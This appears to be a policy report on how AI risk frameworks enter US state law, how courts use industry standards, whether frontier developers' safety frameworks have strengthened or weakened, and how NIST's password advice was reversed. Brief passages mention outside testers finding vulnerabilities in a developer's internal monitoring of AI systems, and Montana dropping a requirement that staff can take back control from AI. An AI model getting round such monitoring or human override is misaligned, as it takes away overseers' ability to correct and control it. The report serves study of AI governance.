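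According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the original bill also required operators to be able to disable the AI system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement but kept the one for a policy. An inspector could have tested whether a power station's staff could take over from the software, but under the enacted law the station can comply with a policy that gives staff no way to do so. This supports the view that frameworks can change paperwork more than practice, although some operators may have a manual override anyway.

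The Montana act also miscites the ISO standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", and the mistake remains in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). The mistake probably does no harm, since the real standard should qualify as another recognised framework.

### What Colorado kept in 2026

Colorado never properly tested its duty. The act was due to apply from February 1, 2026, a date later moved to June 30. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state's attorney general also confirmed he wouldn't enforce it over the summer. By then the governor had signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

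The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as enacted, names neither NIST nor ISO and does not require a risk management programme. Fryc's article can leave readers unsure whether the reference to NIST survived. Fryc reports that a working group had removed outside standards from its proposed revisions, but the article's conclusion still refers to "statutory requirements in Colorado".

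The new law still focuses on decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers must still tell people when they use AI in these decisions, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data. People can ask for a human to reconsider a decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law drops the general duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for annual impact assessments.

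Colorado also dropped a defence tied to the frameworks. Under the 2024 act, a company could defend itself against the attorney general if it had found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The 2026 law instead gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, whether or not they follow any framework. The attorney general decides whether a fix is possible and doesn't have to offer the 60 days to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Complying with the new law is expressly no defence to a claim under any other law.

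The law still sets out a template of sorts, though it doesn't name one. Developers must give deployers a statement of a system's intended uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations, and instructions for use. These items closely match headings in the 2018 model card. The list doesn't include test results, so a developer could comply without reporting how well the system works for any group.

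According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), legislators introduced the replacement on May 1 and the governor signed it on May 14, after final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. A legislature can therefore drop a framework from a statute quickly when enough people support the change. But Colorado removed the duty along with the reference to the framework, so this doesn't show that a legislature would as quickly replace a weak framework with a better one. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

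### A defence in Texas

Texas uses the framework to protect companies. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, bans several uses of AI, and most of the bans on private companies depend on intent. For example, a company may not deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime. Disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent, so an employer doesn't violate the act merely because its screening tool fails the four-fifths rule. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

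Fryc summarises the act as giving a defence to companies that comply with the NIST AI RMF or another recognised framework. The defence is much narrower than that. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes that a violation has occurred
- testing, including red teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
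- an internal review process, if the company also "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework

A company needs to have followed a framework only if it found the violation through internal review. If it found the same violation through red teaming, it gets the same protection even if nobody there has read NIST's guidance. Unlike Colorado's 2024 defence, the text doesn't require the company to fix the violation, though a court might be reluctant to protect a company that found one and let it continue.

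It's unclear what substantial compliance with the profile would mean, since most of NIST's guidance sets no thresholds. If a court accepted a trivial bias test as readily as a demanding one, the defence would encourage trivial testing.

Letting companies choose a framework could lower the standard further. Colorado's 2024 act required alternatives to be about as strict as the act itself. Texas's act requires only that they be nationally or internationally recognised, and doesn't list which ones qualify. A company could therefore qualify for the defence by following the easiest recognised framework.

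### A duty to disclose how standards are used

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with its own safety framework, rather than one the state chooses. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Governor of California (2025) described this as a duty to explain how a company "has incorporated" them, which implies that it has. But a developer that had incorporated very little of them could probably satisfy the statute's wording by honestly describing a weak approach.

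The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes slightly further by requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles incorporating standards. Both states also require the developer to review its framework every year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

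Disclosure can still turn a voluntary standard into a binding one. If a developer's framework says it will test each new model in line with a particular part of the NIST AI RMF, the developer has to run that test, even though no legislator chose it. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time the developer breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The penalty also gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises, which are harder to break. The duty to justify changes partly offsets this, because outsiders can see when a developer removes a specific commitment.

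These laws partly require what large developers were already doing. The New York legislature found that the major companies had made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers gave enough information. Brookings, a think tank, observes that much of California's law codifies what major companies already claim to do. The laws could therefore raise the minimum among large developers that had published little, without requiring much more of the leaders. New York's law also lets developers publish the required information about each new model in a model card or system card, which developers first created voluntarily.

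| Law | What it does with a framework | Framework it names | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Deployers needed a risk programme that was reasonable in light of it | Latest NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Due June 30, 2026; a court blocked enforcement |
| Colorado, 2026 | Nothing | None | January 1, 2027 |
| Montana | Deployers in critical infrastructure must consider it when writing a policy | Latest NIST AI RMF or another recognised framework | Since 2025 |
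| Texas | Companies can use it in one form of defence | Most recent NIST generative AI profile or another recognised framework | Since January 2026 |
| California | Large frontier developers must describe how they approach using standards | None | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers must describe this in detail | None | January 1, 2027 |

### Fixed and moving references

A statute can refer to a specific edition of a framework, such as version 1.0 of January 2023, or to whichever edition is newest. Colorado's 2024 act and the Montana and Texas statutes all refer to the newest edition.

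When a law names a fixed edition of the framework, legislators know exactly what they are voting for, and companies can comply without watching for updates. But the named edition goes out of date. A law tied to the January 2023 framework would not have covered the generative AI profile that NIST added in July 2024, and the Texas Legislature, which normally meets only every second year, could be slow to update it. Until it did, companies would have a legal reason to keep following the old edition, even if everyone agreed that the new one was better.

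A moving reference avoids this if somebody keeps the framework up to date. But it lets NIST change a Texas defence without a vote in Texas. The White House has already told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. If NIST recommended less testing for bias in a later version of the profile, a Texas company could test less and keep its defence. If NIST made the profile stricter, a company could immediately lose its defence without changing anything it does. State courts have sometimes objected to laws that adopt an outside body's future rules, on the ground that a legislature can't give away its power to make law.

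Timing could also cause disputes, because the Texas act protects a defendant that "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the profile but doesn't specify whether that means the most recent at the time of the violation, its discovery or the trial. If NIST changed the profile's title to match the new federal term "Super Intelligence", a court would have to decide whether it was still the document named in the act. In the meantime, the option of using another recognised framework would probably protect most companies. A legislature could prevent many of these disputes by giving companies a year to adapt to each new version.

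New York has a more careful arrangement for incident reports. A state office may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly equal to New York's, and developers can then follow that instead. The office must withdraw the designation if the law or document no longer qualifies. A change to the federal standards therefore doesn't have to become permanent in New York, but the office has to notice it and act. Colorado's 2024 act let its attorney general add frameworks to the list but gave him no express power to remove NIST's.

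### How courts use standards without a statute

A framework can also affect a lawsuit in a state whose laws don't mention it. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a court may look to published standards to decide what that required. Fryc quotes a South Carolina appeals court that called industry standards "often highly probative" of the care a defendant owed, and a federal court in Florida that accepted advisory guidelines as relevant but not conclusive. A company can therefore offer evidence that it followed the NIST AI RMF, and an injured customer can offer evidence that the company ignored a precaution NIST suggests.

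In product liability, by contrast, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took care. Industry standards can still help a court judge whether the design or the warnings were adequate, and most states and the federal courts allow such evidence, according to Fryc. It isn't settled whether AI software counts as a product for this purpose, although people suing chatbot companies have argued that it does.

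Standards can also affect punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. Courts have often treated compliance as a sign of good faith. Fryc lists three exceptions, in which a company followed industry standards but:

- resisted a safer design for economic reasons
- knew about a remaining risk and neither warned people nor fixed it
- knowingly endangered people

Fryc goes further and writes that courts are "already using" frameworks like the NIST AI RMF to define reasonable care. The cases in the article don't support this, since the ones about industry standards date from 1994 to 2021, before NIST released version 1.0 of the framework. It's still reasonable to predict that courts will treat the framework like older voluntary standards.

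### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928, a gale off New Jersey sank coal barges that two tugs were towing from Virginia to New York. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug companies didn't supply them, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't set the legal standard.

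Companies feel legally safe doing what everyone else does, which is one of the main advantages of an entrenched method, and the ruling reduces it. In the earlier example based on Arthur's model, an established method was worth 20 points to a newcomer and a better one 22, but a catalogue listing added 5 points to the established method and kept it ahead. Suppose 4 of those 5 points came from the belief that courts would accept a listed method. If companies learned that courts might not, the established method would be worth 21, and the newcomer would choose the better one.

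The effect is probably smaller in practice. A court can apply Hand's rule only after someone has suffered harm and sued, and the injured person has to identify the better method and show that it would have helped. Radio receivers were cheap, reasonably reliable and already in use on some tugs, whereas a new test for dangerous AI capabilities may have no track record, and a developer that has a better one may keep it secret. Judges may also be less demanding than Hand. Edelman's research found that judges in employment cases often accepted a company's policies without asking whether the policies worked.

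### A company that omits a better safeguard

Suppose a chain of hardware shops in Texas uses a chatbot to advise customers on cleaning products. The chain follows every subcategory of the NIST AI RMF and complies with the generative AI profile. Its staff know that the chatbot sometimes recommends mixing products that give off poisonous gas when combined. They test a filter that stops 19 in 20 of these answers, but it would cost $30,000 a year and slow the chatbot. Managers decide against it and record their reasons. The NIST framework lists accepting a risk as one possible response, so the decision needn't breach any subcategory. A customer then mixes two products on the chatbot's advice, and the gas injures her lungs.

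The Texas act probably doesn't apply. The chain didn't intend to hurt anyone, so the attorney general has no violation to prove and the chain doesn't need the framework defence. The customer can't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

The defence could matter if managers had instead told the chatbot to give worse service to customers with Spanish names, and an internal review had discovered it. If that was unlawful discrimination, the chain could avoid liability under the act by showing substantial compliance with the profile. The missing chemical filter would matter only if a court thought that leaving it out meant the chain hadn't substantially complied.

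In an ordinary negligence case, the filter is central. The chain would present its NIST records as evidence of care. The customer's lawyer would cite *The T.J. Hooper* in reply, because a better safeguard was available and the chain knew about it. Hand later suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If, without the filter, the chatbot caused one poisoning every two years and each did $400,000 of harm, the expected harm would be $200,000 a year. The filter would prevent about $190,000 of that for $30,000. A jury may never see this calculation, but it would probably understand why leaving out the filter was unreasonable.

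The test results would also help the customer show that the filter would probably have stopped the answer that injured her. The chain could argue that she should have read the warning on the bottle, which might reduce what it owed.

The chain's records would then count against it, because they would show that staff had identified the danger, tested a solution and rejected it because of cost and speed. This resembles two of Fryc's exceptions for punitive damages: rejecting a safer design for economic reasons and failing to deal with a known risk. A chain that had never looked for the problem could still be negligent, because Hand's rule depends on whether a precaution was available. But it would have left less evidence of what it knew, so its lawyer would have an easier job. The law can thus discourage the careful record-keeping that the framework recommends.

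Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect companies from product liability claims if they followed outside standards. A deployer would need a risk management framework that incorporated such standards. A developer would have to test its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red teaming results.

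With such a safe harbour, companies that now do nothing might adopt a framework. But a bill of this kind might also let the hardware chain defeat a product liability claim because it followed the framework, even though it knew about the filter. If "best practices" meant whatever most companies did, the industry would set its own legal standard, which Hand refused to allow. A better bill would deny protection to a company that knew of an affordable safeguard and left it out.

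### Adoption and changes in conduct

Laws that mention the NIST AI RMF are much easier to count than companies that follow it. NIST doesn't certify organisations that use the framework, so a count of them has to rely largely on self-reports. A company that says in a survey that it uses the framework may have worked through every subcategory, or may only have used the names of the four functions in a presentation.

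The laws also differ in how much outsiders can see. Colorado's 2024 act allowed the attorney general to demand a deployer's risk policy but exempted it from the state's public records law. Montana doesn't require deployers to file their policies. A company in Texas has to prove compliance only if it relies on the defence in a dispute. California and New York require developers to publish their frameworks, so researchers can count how many cite NIST and check whether they name particular tests. However, the frameworks show only what developers say they use.

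Fryc calls the frameworks "road-tested" and recommends them as good governance, but offers no evidence that companies following them have fewer accidents. Evidence that companies changed their conduct would have to come from inside them. Researchers could compare the tests that similar companies ran before and after one group adopted the framework, and check whether the results led that group to fix more faults or delay more releases. In Montana, they could check how many AI-controlled facilities have a working way to return control to staff, and whether operators added one after writing the required policy.

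## Whether frontier developers converge upward or downward

The safety frameworks that California and New York now require of large frontier developers began as one company's voluntary policy. Rivals then published similar documents, some by choice and others after promising governments they would. Because the frameworks are public, a developer can copy a competitor's stricter test just as easily as a clause that permits weaker safeguards.

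### Who collects developers' practice

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It chose excerpts from the policies and arranged them under nine headings of its own. One is capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. The headings go back to the first edition, in August 2024, which covered only three policies, so a later policy built around other risks can look incomplete. Cohere's policy, for instance, deals with problems such as malware and illegal discrimination, and METR counts it as having no capability thresholds.

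METR has ties to the companies whose safety policies it surveys. It introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to their models. It therefore knows more than most outsiders, but it also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers have a direct say in what its reports contain. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two kinds of threshold that most frameworks use in sequence. The first identifies abilities that could enable extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards. The second sets the conditions under which further training or release is acceptable.

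The G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code, a questionnaire on matters such as how a developer identifies risks and tests its models. Governments and the OECD finalized the questions after testing them with developers. Developers write their own answers, which the OECD publishes without grading them.

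### How the frameworks spread

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to September 19, 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates its first framework to May 17, 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging the other two companies to adopt theirs "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight. This order is consistent with imitation, but all three companies also faced the same public concern about AI.

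At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that the deadline was the next summit, in Paris on February 10–11, 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that February, which suggests the deadline mattered. Pistillo also notes that 17 Chinese developers had made similar commitments.

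METR (2025) counted twelve published policies in both March and December 2025. Eight of the 20 companies that had promised to publish one were therefore missing from its list ten months after the deadline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) count thirteen in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* because they include Shanghai AI Lab.

The safety chapter of the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to give EU regulators a framework that meets certain criteria. About two dozen companies signed the code in its first weeks, though many don't build models powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies whether or not a developer has signed anything. It defines the companies it covers by revenue and computing power, so their number can change.

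Some developers now keep separate documents for legal compliance and for voluntary commitments. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU code. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. This division could weaken enforcement, because California penalises a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, and that penalty may not apply to a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

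### What became common

The most demanding elements are the least common in the twelve policies covered by METR's December 2025 survey. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven cover protecting a model's weights from theft. Nine have capability thresholds, nine specify how often to test and nine give conditions for halting a release. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to testing in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. METR counts an element as present even if the wording is weak. For example, it credits xAI with capability thresholds, although xAI wrote only that it "may utilize" them.

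The clearest upward convergence is on biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the published frameworks mostly contain "slight variations" on one threshold. A model meets it if it would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with other available resources. A developer that had never considered the danger can start from a threshold its rivals have already worked on.

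However, developers can interpret "significantly" differently, and they use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Microsoft with a baseline that includes open-weight models available now. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon without AI, 6% with the best existing model and 7% with a new one. The new model adds 6 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 1 point compared with the best existing model. If ten developers in turn each released a model that added 1 point, each could call its own contribution small, yet the total risk would have risen by 10 points. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum has warned of such "risk creep".

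Even a clear threshold is of limited use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either, and by the time a longer laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each threshold, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The level is "2+" for models that could greatly assist misuse, 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and 4 for models that could fully automate the work of Google DeepMind's AI research teams. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the April 2026 version raised the standard for misuse by adding protection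 against insiders and well-resourced groups. But Google DeepMind can accept a lower level than recommended if its security matches what others apply to similar models.

Commitments to outside testing remain looser. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, promises independent evaluation only if the company decides a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic's current policy is more specific. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see its risk reports with almost nothing removed, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The policy requires such reviews only in certain circumstances, but METR carried out several in 2026. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

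The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a set of expert panel grades published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with a range of outside testers. OpenAI's practice here seems better than its written promise, which is the reverse of decoupling.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 51%, so even Anthropic could gain 17 percentage points by matching its rivals where they scored higher.

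| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% |

The largest gap is in governance, although closing it needs no scientific breakthrough. Any developer could appoint an executive responsible for risk, but only Anthropic had documented a similar position. Copying other developers would help much less with analysing risks, because none had a method that scored well. The scores measure whether the documents contain commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice.

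Some commitments have become less specific. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a rule that set a fixed safety margin between a model's tested abilities and the danger level, and said testing wasn't mature enough to justify a precise figure. In 2026 it largely replaced lists of required controls for future models with a requirement for a strong argument that those models are safe. This is evidence against lock-in, since the company abandoned its early methods within three years. But outsiders can check a list more easily than they can judge an argument.

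### What developers withdrew

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that its first policy, from 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. The policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Later versions gave more weight to what rivals do. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's first frameworks had no clause about rivals' conduct, but both companies added one in 2025.

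| Date | Developer | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | The added risk would be "small" |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Following its own protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones | Some safeguards do much less for society unless all developers use them |
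| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones | The release would "limit the degree" to which OpenAI's safeguards reduce risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | No longer requires its security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft isn't the main route to the harms in question |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Ends its commitment to pause whatever rivals do | If it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections could "set the pace" |

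To use its clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did, publicly announce the change it is making, judge that this change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

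Google DeepMind removed its "may depend on" sentence in September 2025, but rivals' conduct still affects its decisions. The April 2026 version lets it consider whether similar models have few safeguards when it decides if a release is acceptable, because the extra risk from its own model would then be "likely low".

Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit comparisons with competitors' models in six of the thirteen frameworks. Three of the six are from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matches a dangerous rival might not meet it. Most of this wording appeared between October 2024 and April 2025. The companies may have copied one another, or the same competitive pressure may have led them to the same solution.

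There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, restricting a second one may be a heavy burden and prevent little harm. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

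Williams and colleagues object that before relaxing its safeguards to match a rival's, a developer would need to know that the rival's model is as capable as it seems, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them wouldn't add to the total risk. Anthropic couldn't even determine whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and developers keep some safeguards secret. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a model without a safeguard gives fatal advice to one user in a million, a second developer that removes the same safeguard for 100 million users could cause another 100 deaths.

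These clauses let developers relax safeguards, but their existence doesn't show that any developer has used them. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue, had "not yet arisen". It also said it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover.

Rivals' conduct can also tighten Anthropic's obligations. If the company clearly leads in developing a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it promises to match them and to delay until it does. But if even one of those competitors lacks such measures, the promise to match no longer applies. If one rival adopts a better and affordable safeguard, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it,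 but not necessarily a delay.

By the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, four of the five changes in the table suggest slipping standards rather than learning, because the developers justified them by what rivals do or might do. Anthropic justified the fifth with an analysis of threats, but made the change in the same month that it first put the security standard into effect.

The table includes only changes that loosened a commitment. Over the same period, Google DeepMind raised its security standard, and Anthropic began publishing regular risk reports and let the trust that oversees it request outside reviews. Developers have generally promised to report more but have become less willing to promise to stop.

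In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger levels, which they called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Whether the weakest or the strongest moved

No developer had a safety framework in mid-2023, so the average developer's framework was better by early 2025, but the lowest level of practice did not rise. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found no public safety framework at three of the eight companies it assessed in November 2025. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that the top performers were widening their lead.

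The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B- to F, with two companies receiving an F. An F could mean a very poor framework or none, so the grades don't show whether the new laws have improved practice at the weakest companies.

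Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta would have gained one of those two places just because xAI dropped below it. Mistral came last but wasn't in the previous index, so its position isn't evidence that any company got worse. xAI's fall is more informative, because the company had a published framework with numerical thresholds and still received a failing grade for overall safety practice.

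Frontier developers did worse on promises to pause than the ten developers in the earlier example, where the weakest improved while the strongest relaxed. The strongest frontier developers relaxed their promises, and some of the weakest had never made any. The evidence on testing for biological weapons is more consistent with a higher average, since several developers adopted a similar threshold and Anthropic reports that some also adopted filters like its own to block dangerous requests.

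### Two readings of "industry-consensus best practices"

California requires large frontier developers to describe how they approach incorporating "industry-consensus best practices". On one reading, this pushes the developers with the weakest policies to improve. A developer without capability thresholds must still publish a framework, and anyone can compare it with the nine policies in METR's survey that include thresholds. METR (2025) also offers a template that companies with small safety teams can copy, and it marks which parts come from the EU code and which from California's law.

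On the other reading, the phrase lets companies write their own standard. The statute doesn't define a consensus or specify who decides that one exists. Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could build a preliminary consensus on what to measure before official standards bodies take over. Barkett and colleagues object that developers already define, carry out and enforce the policies that are supposed to constrain them. If most frameworks came to include a clause on rivals' conduct, a developer that used it to relax its safeguards could say it was following best practice. Williams and colleagues argue that nobody should accept the clause as best practice without much more analysis and public debate.

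Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting companies lead, since they understood their systems best and conventional regulation couldn't keep pace. The arrangement works better where developers agree. They broadly agree on the biological weapons threshold, so a developer that ignored it would have to explain why. They don't agree on when to pause or how much security each danger requires, so a developer criticized on either point could truthfully reply that no consensus exists.

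The EU code is more demanding, at least on paper. It asks for a "state-of-the-art" framework, defined as one that goes beyond best practice, so a developer can't comply just by matching its rivals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) also looks outside the industry, to the risk management standards that makers of aircraft and medical devices have used for years. AI developers did not write those standards, but somebody would still have to adapt them to dangers that aircraft and medical devices don't pose.

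## Whether an entrenched practice can be replaced

Standards borrowed from older industries stay useful only if somebody replaces the parts that turn out to be wrong. NIST has done this with its password advice, and researchers have since measured how many websites follow the new version.

### How NIST reversed its password advice

In 2004 NIST published guidelines that rated passwords as stronger if the site required capital letters and digits or symbols. Bill Burr, who wrote that part, told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he had found almost no data on real passwords and had relied on a paper from the 1980s. Many organisations required this mix of characters and also made users change their passwords every few months.

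People respond to such rules predictably. Someone who has to add a capital, a digit and a symbol turns "password" into "Password1!", then changes it to "Password2!" when it expires. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested the effect of forced changes using more than 7,700 university accounts. Given an account's old password and unlimited guesses, they could work out a later one within seconds in at least 41% of cases.

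By then, the payment card industry's security standard required companies that handle card payments to make staff use passwords with both letters and digits and change them every 90 days. A company that dropped either rule risked failing its audit, whatever the research showed.

NIST reversed its password advice in 2017. Its new guidelines said that sites "should not" require mixed characters or regular changes. They also added requirements, including a minimum of eight characters and a check against lists of common and stolen passwords. The current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), changed "should not" to "shall not", which NIST uses for requirements rather than recommendations. Sites must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. The minimum length for a password used without a second safeguard rose to 15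 characters.

### How many websites followed

In *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, Alroomi and Li (2023) tested websites in December 2021, about four and a half years after the reversal. Their software tried to open accounts with a series of passwords chosen to reveal each site's rules. If a site accepted a password made only of letters, for example, it didn't require a digit. They got usable results for 20,119 of the million most popular sites.

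| | All 20,119 sites | Those among the 10,000 most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Met NIST's 2004 guidelines at the lowest level | 42.1% | 77.9% |
| Met the recommendations ("should") of 2017 | 30.8% | 34.6% |
| Met the requirements ("shall") of 2017 | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| Required at least one digit | 18% | 29% |
| Rejected a common stolen password | 12% | 16% |

The 42.1% includes many sites that met the lowest level of the 2004 guideline just by requiring a long enough password, so it isn't the share of sites that still imposed the old rules. Alroomi and Li also point out that a matching policy doesn't show that the site's owner had read the guideline.

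A better measure of the old practice is the share of sites that required particular kinds of character. Alroomi and Li put this at 15%, but their detailed results imply at least 22%: 18% required a digit, and about another 4% had a looser rule, such as any two of four types of character, with no minimum for any one type. The most popular sites were more likely to require digits, although they also came closer to most guidelines.

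The 2017 reversal asked sites to stop requiring mixed characters in passwords and start checking for stolen ones. Most sites didn't require mixed characters, but that included sites that had never had any rules. About 12% accepted a single-character password. Few sites checked for stolen passwords, which takes software that popular website packages often didn't supply. A curator who counted only the sites without the discredited rule would have concluded that the reversal had largely succeeded.

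The sample leaves out sites that have complicated sign-up forms or that check an email address or phone number first. It also doesn't cover forced changes, because the software never returned to an account after opening it.

### The curator's delay and the users' delay

NIST took seven years to change its advice after the 2010 study, and another eight to make the change a requirement. The last step was slow partly because NIST revised its whole set of identity guidelines together. According to NIST, that revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. Consultation helps catch mistakes, but the old wording stays in force in the meantime.

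Other guidance has gone longer without revision. In October 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the first revision of its 2006 security handbook for executives. The agency acknowledges that threats, regulations and its own guidelines have changed substantially since the original.

The users' delay has different causes, one of which is that auditors work from other standards. In March 2022, nearly five years after NIST's reversal, the payment card industry issued a new version of its standard. It kept the requirement to change passwords every 90 days for staff accounts protected only by a password, but let companies avoid it by continuously analysing the security of those accounts. A company could therefore agree with NIST and still have a good reason to keep the old rule.

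Software defaults are another cause. In Alroomi and Li's sample, 38% of sites had a minimum password length of exactly five characters. They looked at 500 of these sites and found that 85% used Shopify, a platform for building online shops, whose support staff confirmed that five was the default. Shopify could bring roughly a third of all the sites in the sample up to the recommended length by raising its default to eight.

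The owner of a small online shop probably never chose its five-character password minimum, and gains nothing from other shops having the same one. So this isn't what Arthur calls lock-in, where a method's users make it more attractive to the next adopter. The 90-day rule is closer to lock-in, because companies keep it to satisfy auditors, who expect it because their standard requires it. But a single survey can't show whether companies had wanted to abandon the rule all along. Finding that out would require following the same companies before and after NIST's reversal.

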